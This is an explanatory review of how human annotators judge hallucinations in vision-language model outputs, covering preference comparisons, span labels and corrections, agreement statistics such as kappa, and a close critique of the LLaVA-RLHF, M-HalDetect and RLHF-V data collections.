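# Human Annotators Judging Hallucination in Image-Text Responses: Cost, Agreement and Attention

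## What annotators are asked to judge, and how agreement is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about a scene and describe images for blind users. The answers tend to be fluent, but they often mention things that are not in the picture. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to pay people to judge a model's responses against the image, then train the model on their judgements. The result depends on what those people were asked to judge and how well they did it.

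### Hallucination and visual grounding

A hallucination is a claim in a response that the image does not support, such as an absent object or a wrong colour, count or position. A response is visually grounded when the image supports its claims. Early studies counted only absent objects as hallucinations. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), later studies added wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects, and some now count any inaccuracy. A response that omits part of the image may be unhelpful, but the omission is not a hallucination.

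An example photograph shows a woman in a green apron behind two crates of oranges at a market stall. A card on one crate gives the price as 3 euros, and nobody else is in view. A model produces two descriptions. The first reads, "A woman in a green apron stands behind a stall with two crates of oranges." The second reads, "A woman in a green apron weighs oranges on a brass scale for a waiting customer. Three crates of fruit stand in front of her, and a card gives the price as 2 euros."

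Everything in the first description is true. The second contains four errors, which fall into three of the classes that Mickus, Savelli and colleagues gave their annotators in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026). The scale and the customer are inventions, the third crate is a miscount, and the price is a misreading of visible text. If the description had called the apron blue, that would have been a mischaracterisation, their term for something present but wrongly described. Other schemes classify errors differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), for instance, puts wrong counts among object-level errors, so the shares of error types in two studies can seldom be compared directly.

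An annotator who doesn't look at the photograph may well prefer a description with invented details, because it sounds closely observed. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, found some evidence that people prefer detail. They showed 30 people images with pairs of descriptions, and when the two were equally long, participants favoured the one with more distinct details over the one with more padding. Those details came from human captions, so the study did not test invented ones, but someone who never looks at the image cannot tell the two apart. An automatic measure of fit between text and image did respond to false details. Kapur and colleagues used it to rank 5,000 photographs against each of 37 verified captions. After a model falsified one detail in each caption, the average rank of the correct photograph slipped from about 17 to 31. Annotators comparing captions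 for *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned images, were explicitly warned that longer captions "may sound detailed but include fabricated content".

Annotators also need a rule for claims that the picture can neither confirm nor refute. Suppose the second description ended by saying that the stall is popular with local families. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark a factual claim as a hallucination if they could not verify it from the image, but to accept expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) has a separate class for plausible interpretation, which would probably include the remark about families. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts conflicts with world knowledge as hallucinations, as well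 as conflicts with the image. The same sentence can therefore be an error in one dataset and acceptable in another, even if no annotator made a mistake.

### Three kinds of label

A comparison is one annotator's choice between two responses to the same image and question. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built LLaVA-RLHF, the first large case, on such choices. Each comparison becomes a record of the image, the question, the two responses and the winner. From many such records researchers train a reward model, a second model that takes an image, a question and a response and returns a single number as a score. For each record, training tries to make this quantity small:

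loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Applying σ to the gap between the two scores gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the reward model most strongly on pairs where its ranking differs from the annotator's. Reinforcement learning then changes the vision-language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

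The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing a response. If someone picks the second market description because it reads better, the reward model learns to give higher scores to brass scales and waiting customers. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum of three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial features that happen to accompany it (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. A verdict on the whole response doesn't separate these parts, and it is hard to give when each response has its own merits and flaws.

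A span label records whether a stretch of a response is accurate. On the second market description, an annotator would mark the scale, the customer, the word "Three" and the price, but not the green apron. Gunjal and colleagues offered four classes: accurate, inaccurate, analysis (for interpretation) and, as a last resort, unsure. To train a reward model, they attached each label to the last token (a word or part of one) of its stretch and taught the model to predict the label at that point. They also trained a coarser version on whole sentences, counting a sentence as inaccurate if any stretch of it was. In another variant, they used span labels to train the vision-language model directly, without a reward model, by raising the probability of accurate stretches and lowering that of inaccurate ones, both relative to the original model. When several people mark the same response, a dataset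 can keep their disagreement. Mickus and colleagues record the share of annotators who marked each character, so a stretch marked by two out of three has the value 0.67.

In a correction, an annotator rewrites only the wrong parts of a response. The second market description might become: "A woman in a green apron stands behind a stall. Two crates of fruit stand in front of her, and a card gives the price as 3 euros." The corrected text serves as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Yu and colleagues trained on such pairs with a form of direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss as above, but the score r now measures how much more probable a response is under the model in training than under a frozen copy of the starting model. Their version gives extra weight to the rewritten words. Because the two texts share most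 of their wording, the model has less stray variation in style to pick up.

### Percent agreement and kappa

To find out how far such labels depend on the person who gave them, researchers hand the same items to two or more annotators. Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to read and hard to compare across studies, for two reasons that Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out. Fewer options mean more matches by luck: two people who guess at random between response A and response B will match half the time, but only a third of the time once "tie" is an option. Luck also produces more matches when one label is much commoner than the others. Kappa corrects for both:

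kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 responses, and each calls 90 of them hallucinated. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "hallucinated" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the responses and "clean" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 86 responses, kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Kappa is low because they rarely agree on which responses are clean. Each calls 10 clean, but only 3 of those are the same. If each had called half the responses hallucinated, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. This dependence of kappa on how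 common each label is is called the prevalence effect.

Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators agree on most labels, if nearly all the labels fall into one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators record whether 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct".

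Hallucination rates vary enough between models to affect kappa. Yu and colleagues had people check responses from several models and found hallucinations in 81% of those from LLaVA, an open model from 2023, and 46% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from the same year. At those rates, chance agreement on a yes-or-no label would be about 69% for LLaVA's responses and 50% for GPT-4V's, so equally careful annotators could have quite different kappas. The rate also depends on the unit of judgement. Chen and colleagues labelled individual claims and counted a whole response as hallucinated if it contained at least one hallucinated claim. Under that rule, a response with eight claims, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, has an 83% chance of counting as hallucinated. Asking annotators to choose between two responses mostly avoids the problem. If the researcher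 shuffles which response comes first and allows no ties, each position should win about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one label dominates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* objects that if two annotators call nearly everything hallucinated because nearly everything is, kappa gives them no credit for being right. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.881 on the trials where kappa was 0.042. Mickus and colleagues, whose samples differed in hallucination rate by design, measured agreement on whether a response hallucinates with a statistic that fixes chance agreement at 50%. On the 100 responses above, it would give 0.72 where kappa gives 0.22. However, Artstein and Poesio point out that researchers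 can inflate fixed-chance statistics by adding categories that nobody uses.

Percent agreement is the better figure for estimating how often a second annotator would have given a different label, while kappa is better for judging whether annotators can pick out the rare clean response from the rest. The invented pair's kappa of 0.22 fairly reflects that they mostly cannot. A reader who has both figures and the rate of each label can answer either question.

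Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators and computes chance agreement from each one's own rate of using each label. Fleiss's kappa is for several annotators. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes how to calculate it from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, averaged over items, with chance agreement computed from the pooled label rates of all annotators. With three annotators and a yes-or-no label, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores one third, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Chen and colleagues reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.822 with three graduate-level annotators. For span labels, neither kappa measures whether two people marked the same words, so Mickus and colleagues also measured overlap, dividing the text both annotators marked by the text either marked.

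### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement shows that annotators apply the instructions in the same way, but they may still be wrong. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers can share a prejudice. If neither annotator reads the price card at the market stall, they will wrongly agree that 2 euros is correct. Estimating an error rate from agreement therefore requires further assumptions, usually that annotators make mistakes independently.

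Different people often make the same mistakes about images. POPE, a widely used hallucination test, asks models whether a given object is in a photograph. Its answer key comes from human labels in COCO, an older image collection. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked the 500 photographs and settled each answer by consensus. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The original annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli, and had missed people in the background or behind glass. A second annotator in a hurry could easily do the same. Looking more carefully would not settle the ambiguous cases, because they depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. After the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous questions removed,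 the model that had ranked first on average fell to tenth. The recheck may also contain shared errors, since it relies on two people's consensus.

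## How LLaVA-RLHF collected its human comparisons

LLaVA-RLHF is a version of LLaVA that Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 human comparisons. They described how they collected the comparisons in a 2023 preprint and in the peer-reviewed 2024 version. Both versions include the instructions that workers received, but only the 2024 version includes figures on the workforce.

### Where the responses came from

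The questions came from LLaVA's training data, roughly 158,000 conversations about images. GPT-4 had written the conversations from captions and object locations, without seeing the images. Sun and colleagues kept 60,000 of them out of the first stage of training, using 10,000 for the comparisons and 50,000 for reinforcement learning. For each comparison, they discarded the last answer in the conversation and had a model write new ones.

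The model generated its responses at a temperature of 0.7. A language model picks each word at random according to computed probabilities, and a temperature below 1 favours the likelier words. At 0.7, each probability is raised to the power 1/0.7, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If there are only two possible words, a 60% chance becomes 64% and a 90% chance becomes 96%. Two samples from one model therefore tend to match where one word is much likelier than the rest and differ where several have similar probabilities. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong price for the card at the market stall, both descriptions will probably give the price as 2 euros, and choosing between them cannot penalise the mistake.

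Sun and colleagues give two different accounts of which model generated the responses that workers compared. They name their own fine-tuned model in the main text, but the base LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters in an appendix. The difference affects how many errors the workers had to find, because on the paper's hallucination benchmark the base model hallucinated in 76% of its answers and the fine-tuned model of the same size in 67%.

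In conversations with several turns, workers saw the earlier answers as context. GPT-4 had written those answers, and Sun and colleagues knew that some contained hallucinations. For reinforcement learning, they used only the first question of each conversation to avoid building on false answers, but they mention no such precaution for the comparisons. A worker could therefore see a response that fitted the conversation but contradicted the image.

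### Two questions in a fixed order

Each worker saw the image, the conversation so far and two responses. The instructions defined hallucinations as "inaccuracies unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge" and told workers to put honesty first. Workers were to choose the response that hallucinated less, and to consider helpfulness only when both were free of hallucinations.

The form split this rule into two questions. Workers first chose which response had fewer hallucinations in terms of the image, or declared a tie. If they declared a tie, they then chose which response was more helpful or less incorrect. "Less incorrect" covers the case where both responses are equally wrong, which the instructions omit. The first question also narrows the definition by mentioning only the image, so workers had to decide for themselves whether a false remark about the world counted.

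A worker comparing the two market descriptions can stop after the first question, because one has no errors and the other has four. If the worker instead compared the accurate description with "This is a market stall", which is also true, the two would tie on the first question, and the worker would choose the fuller description on the second.

Sun and colleagues took the idea from work on text models in which annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They wanted to distinguish responses that are merely less helpful from responses that contradict the image, and to prompt workers to look for hallucinations. If workers had only been asked to pick the better response, some could reasonably have preferred an informative answer with one wrong detail and others a dull but correct one. The dataset would then have mixed their standards.

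The fixed order favors responses that make fewer claims, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. "I can't tell from this picture" ranks above a detailed paragraph with one miscounted crate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their benchmark, where short or evasive answers can score well.

They then folded both answers into one preference. The training record shows which response won, but not which question decided the matter. A simplified reward model shows what this loses:

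r = b × helpfulness − a × hallucinations

The instructions tell annotators to weight hallucination so heavily that no gain in helpfulness can make up for an extra hallucination. The training loss does not enforce this priority. The reward model has to infer it from pairs in which the less helpful response won because it was more accurate, and those pairs are not labeled. The model may also learn the weight on helpfulness more easily than the weight on hallucination, because much of what makes a response helpful can be judged from the text alone, while detecting a hallucination requires checking the text against the image.

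How much this matters depends on how many comparisons reached the second question. Sun and colleagues do not report that number, but it may be large. When three evaluators later compared LLaVA-RLHF with the fine-tuned model it started from, 41 of 96 comparisons were ties for the smaller version and 36 of 96 for the larger. These figures are only a rough guide because those evaluators judged responses from two different models.

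Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later. With separate scores for honesty and helpfulness, they could have built the priority of honesty into the reward, for instance by ignoring helpfulness until a response reached a minimum level of honesty.

### The worked examples

The instructions came with worked examples, each with a label and an explanation. Sun and colleagues print three.

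One example shows a crowded shopping street. The first response mentions an Apple store, at least 13 people, a car and a truck. The second says the city is possibly Hong Kong and describes a man with an umbrella. The label favours the second response because, according to the explanation, it is wrong only about the umbrella, while the first is wrong about the store and the vehicles. The guess about Hong Kong isn't counted as an error, presumably because of the "possibly". The objection about the store is hard to follow, since the explanation says the street has an Apple "shop" but not an Apple "store".

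In another example, the question is what a beginner should be careful about in conditions like those of the skier in the photograph. Both responses are mostly general advice, and both count as factual in the explanation, so the choice depends on helpfulness. The second response is preferred because it mentions the risks of cross-country skiing.

The remaining example asks how a cat benefits from its sleeping place. Response 1 describes a white cat on a black couch with its front paws tucked under its chest. Response 2 calls the couch soft and enclosed and compares it to the snug places cats find in the wild or in their mother's womb. According to the printed label, Response 1 has fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation beneath it, Response 1 is wrong because the paws are in front of the chest, and Response 2 is factual and more helpful.

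Sun and colleagues printed this contradiction in both the preprint and the peer-reviewed version. A diagram in the peer-reviewed version uses shortened forms of the same two responses and marks the one about comfort as better, with fewer hallucinations. This matches the explanation, so the label is probably a mistake. It would be an easy mistake to make, because the abstract describes the task as finding the more hallucinated response, while annotators had to pick the less hallucinated one on the form.

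The wrong label may appear only in the paper, and it is unknown whether the workers saw it. If they did, a worker who read the labels and skipped the explanations could have thought the task was to pick the worse response. If they saw a corrected label, Response 2 was the right choice in all three examples, so the workers got no practice at recognising a better Response 1. None of the examples shows a pair with equally serious errors either.

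The standard in the cat example is also odd. A response loses for a small mistake about the position of the paws, but the comparison with a womb is not mentioned as a problem, although the image cannot support it.

### Twenty-eight workers

Sun and colleagues hired 28 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and selected them with a five-question qualification test. They do not give the pass mark. A test this short can only sort people roughly. Someone guessing between two options has a 3% chance of getting all five right and a 19% chance of getting at least four. Someone who judges 80% of comparisons correctly has only a 33% chance of getting all five right.

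The workers labelled about 540 comparisons each on average, but the work was very unevenly spread:

| Position in the workforce | Comparisons labelled |
|---|---|
| Least active worker | 30 |
| Lowest quarter | 81 or fewer |
| Lower half | 278 or fewer |
| Lowest three quarters | 419 or fewer |
| Most active worker | 4,006 |

The 28 workers averaged 540 annotations, or about 15,100 in total. One worker supplied roughly a quarter of these, and the less active half of the workers supplied at most about a sixth.

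The total is about 5,100 larger than the dataset. Part of the excess probably comes from trials and from the repeated labels that Sun and colleagues used to measure agreement, which was 69%, on a separate set. Sun and colleagues give no breakdown. If all 4,006 of the busiest worker's labels went into the final dataset, that person supplied 40% of its labels, but the share could be much lower.

Individual habits partly cancel out when many people each contribute a few labels, but a habit behind a quarter of the labels does not. Suppose the busiest worker chose the longer response 70% of the time, and everyone else chose it half the time. The longer response would then win about 55% of all comparisons, and the reward model could learn to favor length even though 27 of the 28 workers had no such preference. Similarly, if the busiest worker declared a tie whenever errors were hard to find, the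 question about helpfulness would decide those comparisons.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons might not reveal the problem. Sun and colleagues set aside 500 comparisons to decide when to stop training it. If they drew these at random, the busiest worker probably labeled roughly a quarter of them, and a reward model that had learned that worker's habits would score higher as a result. The busiest worker may also have been the most careful, but Sun and colleagues report no accuracy figures for individual workers, so we can't tell from their account.

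### Checks that the account does not mention

Sun and colleagues report no further attention checks after the qualification test, and they don't mention gold items, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in with the real ones. Readers cannot tell from their figures whether a worker who checked the images carefully during the test stopped doing so a week later.

The LLaVA-RLHF paper also doesn't report working times. The busiest worker made 4,006 comparisons, which would have taken 67 hours at one minute each or 11 hours at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is too short to read two paragraphs and check them against a photograph. Even a median time per worker would help to tell these cases apart.

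LLaVA-RLHF collected about 15,100 annotations for 10,000 comparisons, so nearly half of the comparisons, at minimum, were judged by only one person. Sun and colleagues may have run checks that they did not report, but the whole collection cost $5,000 including trials, which would not have paid for many.

Sun and colleagues released the comparisons as a 31-megabyte file with 10,000 samples, but their project page does not describe its fields. If the file identifies the worker behind each comparison, other researchers could retrain the reward model without the busiest worker's comparisons and see what changes. If it records the answers to the two questions separately, they could also train the honesty model that Sun and colleagues put off.

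### Later collections

Some later studies kept only the question about hallucination. This works well for evaluating models, because ties are usable when the aim is to count wins. *LPOI* (2025), which introduces a training method, had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 80 image-question pairs. They chose the response that was more accurate and reliable given the image, or called a tie. *LookBack* (2026), which introduces a way to score responses by their use of the image, asked participants which of two descriptions was more visually faithful. Six people judged each of 50 pairs, shown in shuffled order, and called ties in 44 of the 300 judgements. Two selection methods had disagreed on all of these pairs, so the tie rate may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

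A reward model trained on comparisons needs a winner for every pair, so tied pairs can't be used for training. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) dealt with ties by changing the responses. Annotators wrote a correct answer to serve as the winner when all the responses to a question were equally poor, and added deliberate errors to create a loser when they were equally good. This avoids LLaVA-RLHF's switch from honesty to helpfulness, but deliberate errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

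The collection was also far larger. Zhang and colleagues drew questions from several existing datasets, including LLaVA-RLHF, and had newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fresh responses. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the responses to about 30,000 questions for helpfulness, faithfulness to the visual content and ethics, giving written reasons for each score. They then ranked the responses overall and justified the ranking. Since a ranking of four responses contains up to six comparisons, this produced more than 120,000 comparisons. Eight experts checked samples and sent weak work back. Because the annotation was so detailed, image questions that called for long responses took more than eight minutes each on average.

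Zhang and colleagues also trained their reward model on the annotators' reasons, which gave it some indication of why a response won. The model learns to write a critique of a response before scoring it. The annotators' original notes were accurate but too brief to help much, so GPT-4o first expanded them, under instructions not to add speculation.

When workers score several qualities separately, high scores on the others can outweigh a low score for honesty. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong et al., 2025) had 30 full-time workers score conversations that mix text with images, some of them generated by a model. Workers gave each turn up to 3 points on each of four qualities: consistency between text and image, visual quality, coherence with the conversation, and text quality. They scored whole conversations on five more and then gave preferences based on the aggregated scores. If the scores for a turn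 were simply added, a turn with 1 point for consistency and 3 for each other quality would get 10 points and beat a turn with 3 for consistency and 2 for each other quality, which would get 9. The first turn may contain clear errors about the image, and LLaVA-RLHF's rule would have rejected it. However, *INTERMT* had much stronger checks than LLaVA-RLHF. A quality-control team reviewed all annotations, and the researchers audited 20%.

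Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, stayed closer to the two-question form and added most of the safeguards missing from Sun and colleagues' account. They collected comparisons to train a judge model, using images mostly chosen to mislead. The form first asked which response, if either, had each of five problems, including misreading a visual illusion and making things up. It then asked which response was better. Two raters judged every pair independently, without knowing which models had written the responses. Each rater scored both responses from 0 to 10 and wrote a rationale of at least 60 words. A senior reviewer made the final decision when the raters preferred different responses, named conflicting problems or gave scores four or more points apart. One item in ten was a gold item, and annotators whose accuracy or agreement fell too low were retrained.

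The form showed a reference answer next to the two responses, such as "Two people" for a question about how many people were in the picture. This makes errors quicker to find, but it also lets an annotator compare the texts without looking at the image. The gold items would not reveal this, because an annotator who relied on a correct reference answer would get them right. If the reference answer were wrong, both raters could make the same mistake, and the senior reviewer would miss it because they agreed.

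## Marking and correcting errors instead of choosing between responses

When two responses are long, both often contain errors, which makes it harder to choose between them. Suppose one description of the market stall mentions a brass scale that isn't there but is otherwise correct, while another omits the scale but gets the number of crates and the price wrong. An annotator who counts errors will choose the first description, but one who considers an invented object worse than two wrong numbers will choose the second. Both have followed the instruction to pick the response with less hallucination, and neither choice records which details were wrong.

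Yu and colleagues object to comparisons on these grounds. They write that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking of such responses and that this has harmed existing datasets. They support this with an example but give no disagreement rate. They add that even a clearly better response may be wrong. If both responses misread a clock, for example, the comparison does not show the correct time.

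A comparison without ties also has only two possible outcomes, whereas there are 41,664 ways to mark three wrong words in a 64-word response. These counts exaggerate the difference, because some words are much more likely to be wrong than others, but a model can still learn more from a marked response than from a comparison. But marking requires the annotator to check every detail against the image, which takes longer and so costs more per response.

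### Marking each stretch of a description

For M-HalDetect, an early collection of span labels, Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 photographs from the validation part of COCO, because models might have memorised text from the training part. They gave each photograph to InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model from 2023, with a randomly chosen request for a description. Requests from InstructBLIP's own training data led to rather similar descriptions, so the researchers added new requests. The model wrote four descriptions of each photograph, 16,000 in total, at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more variety than LLaVA-RLHF's 0.7.

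Ten annotators, recruited through a labelling service run by the company Scale AI, marked them. To qualify, each had to score at least 85% in a training course. They saw a photograph with its four descriptions and sorted stretches of text into four classes:

| Class | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Objects that are in the image, with correct descriptions and relations |
| Inaccurate | Absent objects, wrong descriptions and implausible interpretations |
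| Analysis | Subjective interpretation or reasoning that the image does not directly show |
| Unsure | Anything the annotator cannot place, as a last resort |

When Gunjal and colleagues merged the analysis class with the accurate class, their reward model gave very high scores to interpretive remarks, probably because a harmless generality is easier to recognise than a correct crate count. Treating analysis as an error in direct training left 70% of the descriptive content accurate, about the same as the 71% before training, while ignoring analysis raised the figure to 83%. The researchers suspect that this is because InstructBLIP often ends with an interpretive sentence, and a model that learns to avoid that sentence keeps describing the image until it starts adding false details.

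Two of the labelling rules introduce errors into the labels. Annotators could skip a few words when a sentence had many stretches to mark, and unmarked words counted as accurate. Gunjal and colleagues noticed annotators skipping punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features", which does no harm. But mistakes that annotators overlook also count as accurate. If an annotator doesn't notice the price card, "2 euros" is labelled accurate, and direct training makes the model more likely to write it.

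The other rule, for the version with one label per sentence, counted any sentence containing a stretch marked "unsure" as inaccurate. If the card is too blurred to read, a description that gives the correct price of 3 euros is counted as a hallucination. This biases the labels in the opposite direction from the rule on unmarked words, but the two don't cancel out, because they affect different sentences. A reward model could learn to penalize small details in general, whether or not they are right. Gunjal and colleagues don't report how often annotators chose "unsure", so the size of the problem is unknown.

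The labels were still useful. The researchers had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each of 50 new photographs and kept the one that their sentence-level reward model scored highest. People marked these descriptions under the same instructions and judged 87% of the descriptive words accurate, compared with 71% for the model's ordinary output. The lowest-scoring descriptions were 53% accurate. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 descriptions from a different model, mPLUG-Owl, raised accuracy from 48% to 71%. LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 80% to 83%. Gunjal and colleagues list as a limitation that some descriptions became slightly more generic after training.

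### Rewriting only the wrong parts

A span label marks a mistake but doesn't include the correction. Training against "2 euros" makes that price less likely, but it doesn't make "3 euros" more likely than "4 euros". Yu and colleagues criticised M-HalDetect for this and collected corrections instead.

Some of the 1,400 prompts came from an existing training dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the others to request image descriptions. Muffin, an open model built on a language model with 13 billion parameters, wrote the responses. Annotators then rewrote only the wrong segments. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about one correction for every 24 words. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as colour for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and miscellaneous errors for the rest.

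Yu and colleagues justify this procedure with their three-part account of what separates a preferred response from a rejected one, which they write as:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

In the equation, Yp is the behaviour people want, Ys is the shallow bias from superficial features, and Yn is the random variation in phrasing. Yn only slows learning, but Ys can mislead the model, which may earn a high score just by using a favoured phrase. The equation is conceptual, since nobody can measure the three terms in a given pair of responses. According to Yu and colleagues, corrections exclude both Ys and Yn.

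This is largely true for Yn. In the second sentence of the market description, the correction changes only "Three" to "Two" and "2" to "3". But the first sentence needed a new ending after the scale and the customer were removed, and one annotator might write "stands behind a stall" where another would write "is standing at a market stall". Some variation in wording therefore remains in the rewritten words, which receive extra weight in training.

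Shallow bias is harder to remove. The original market description has 34 words and the corrected one has 28, because the natural way to correct an invented object is to delete it. As objects are the largest category of error, corrected responses may often be shorter and mention fewer things, and a model could learn to say less. Compared with Muffin, the trained model's score fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. However, its score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation, and from 33.4 to 40.0 for informativeness on another test. The model did not learn to say very little, but its lower score for detail is consistent with some of this bias remaining.

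Corrections have an advantage when an annotator misses an error. If the annotator doesn't notice the wrong price, "2 euros" appears in both the preferred and the rejected text. Under ordinary direct preference optimization, words before the first correction contribute equally to both scores and cancel exactly. Later unchanged words nearly cancel, because only the text before them differs. Training therefore has little effect on the missed error, whereas M-HalDetect's rule rewards it. A mistaken correction does more damage than a missed error, because it trains the model to replace a true detail with a false one.

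### What the corrections contributed

Yu and colleagues changed the training method as well as the labels. Ordinary direct preference optimization adds up the log probabilities of all the words in a response. Their version uses a weighted average:

log π(y|x) = (1/N) × (sum over unchanged words + γ × sum over corrected words)

Here log π(y|x) is the value assigned to response y given the image and prompt x, and both sums add log probabilities. N is the number of unchanged words plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and they set γ to 5. If 5 words in a 64-word response are corrections, they carry 8% of the weight in a plain average and 30% in this one. Dividing by N also stops longer responses from scoring higher just because of their length.

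To see what each step added, the researchers had people mark hallucinations in responses to 146 test prompts. The figures below are the percentages of responses with at least one error of each kind. VQAv2 is an older dataset of short questions about images, with human-written answers.

| Model | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
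| Muffin trained on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| With corrections, ordinary loss | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| With corrections, weighted loss | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The weighted loss made little difference overall. The gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three of the 146 responses. The weighted version had fewer position errors but more number errors. It also adjusts for length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of γ.

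Half of the total improvement came from training on VQAv2, without any corrections. That training accounts for most of the drop in number errors, but object and position errors fell only once the corrections were added. The 34.8% reduction in Muffin's hallucination rate reported in the abstract covers only object errors. For errors of any kind, the reduction was 26%, including the contribution of VQAv2.

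### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 comparisons

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from each correction than from each comparison. They replaced their own data with 2,200 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF and measured hallucination on the same 146 prompts. A model trained on 200 corrected responses reached a comparable hallucination rate.

This is a ratio of 11 to 1 in labelled examples, but a corrected response contains several judgements. At an average of 2.65 corrections each, 200 responses contain about 530 corrected segments, which makes the ratio about 4 to 1. Neither ratio measures labour, since rewriting a response takes longer than choosing between two.

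Besides the type of label, the experiment also changed which model wrote the responses. Muffin learned from corrections to its own responses, whereas the comparisons used responses from a version of LLaVA. The corrections therefore dealt with mistakes that Muffin makes, and many of the comparisons may not have. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. When they used their corrections of Muffin's text to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, while Muffin's fell by about 15% between the VQAv2 stage and the final model.

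The style of the responses differed too. LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons cover the last answer in a conversation, while many of the corrected responses answer requests for a detailed description. Of the 146 test prompts, 50 are also requests of this kind. Yu and colleagues kept the test instructions out of the training data, but the kind of task was the same.

They also don't explain how they chose 2,200 of the 10,000 comparisons. They call the 2,200 preference data on hallucination, which might mean that workers chose between the responses in these pairs based on the question about errors, not on helpfulness. If workers decided many of the pairs on helpfulness, the comparisons had little chance of reducing hallucination.

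The gap is wide enough that the form of the label probably explains some of it, but the experiment can't show how much. A fairer test would use the same Muffin responses for comparison and correction, pay annotators for the same number of hours on each task, and train with the same loss.

### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach is to divide a response into short claims and judge each one. The second market description would become a list: there is a woman, her apron is green, she is weighing oranges, the scale is brass, a customer is waiting, and so on. Annotators must give an explicit answer for every claim, so an error they skip is not counted as accurate.

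The size of the unit that annotators judge affects how well the labels fit. In *BetterCheck* (2025), which tested captions of traffic scenes, people saw an image with one sentence at a time and labeled the sentence correct or incorrect. This is quick, but a sentence with three true details and one false one fits neither label well. In *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024), annotators judged single propositions, and most of them usually agreed. A text-only model also judged the propositions, using a detailed caption instead of the image. Its labels correlated with the human majority at 0.73 for a set of human-written captions and 0.67 for a synthetic set, where 1 would be a perfect match. A good caption can therefore replace the image for many claims, but not all.

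*VCap* (2026) separates looking at the image from reading the response. The annotator first checks a proposition against the image alone, and may call it undecidable if the object is absent, hidden or too blurred to make out. The annotator then finds the matching passage in the caption and compares the two. After checking the propositions for five captions of the same image, the annotator ranks the captions separately for accuracy, completeness and level of detail. A caption with little content can rank high for accuracy and low for completeness, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's form combined such differences into a single choice of winner.

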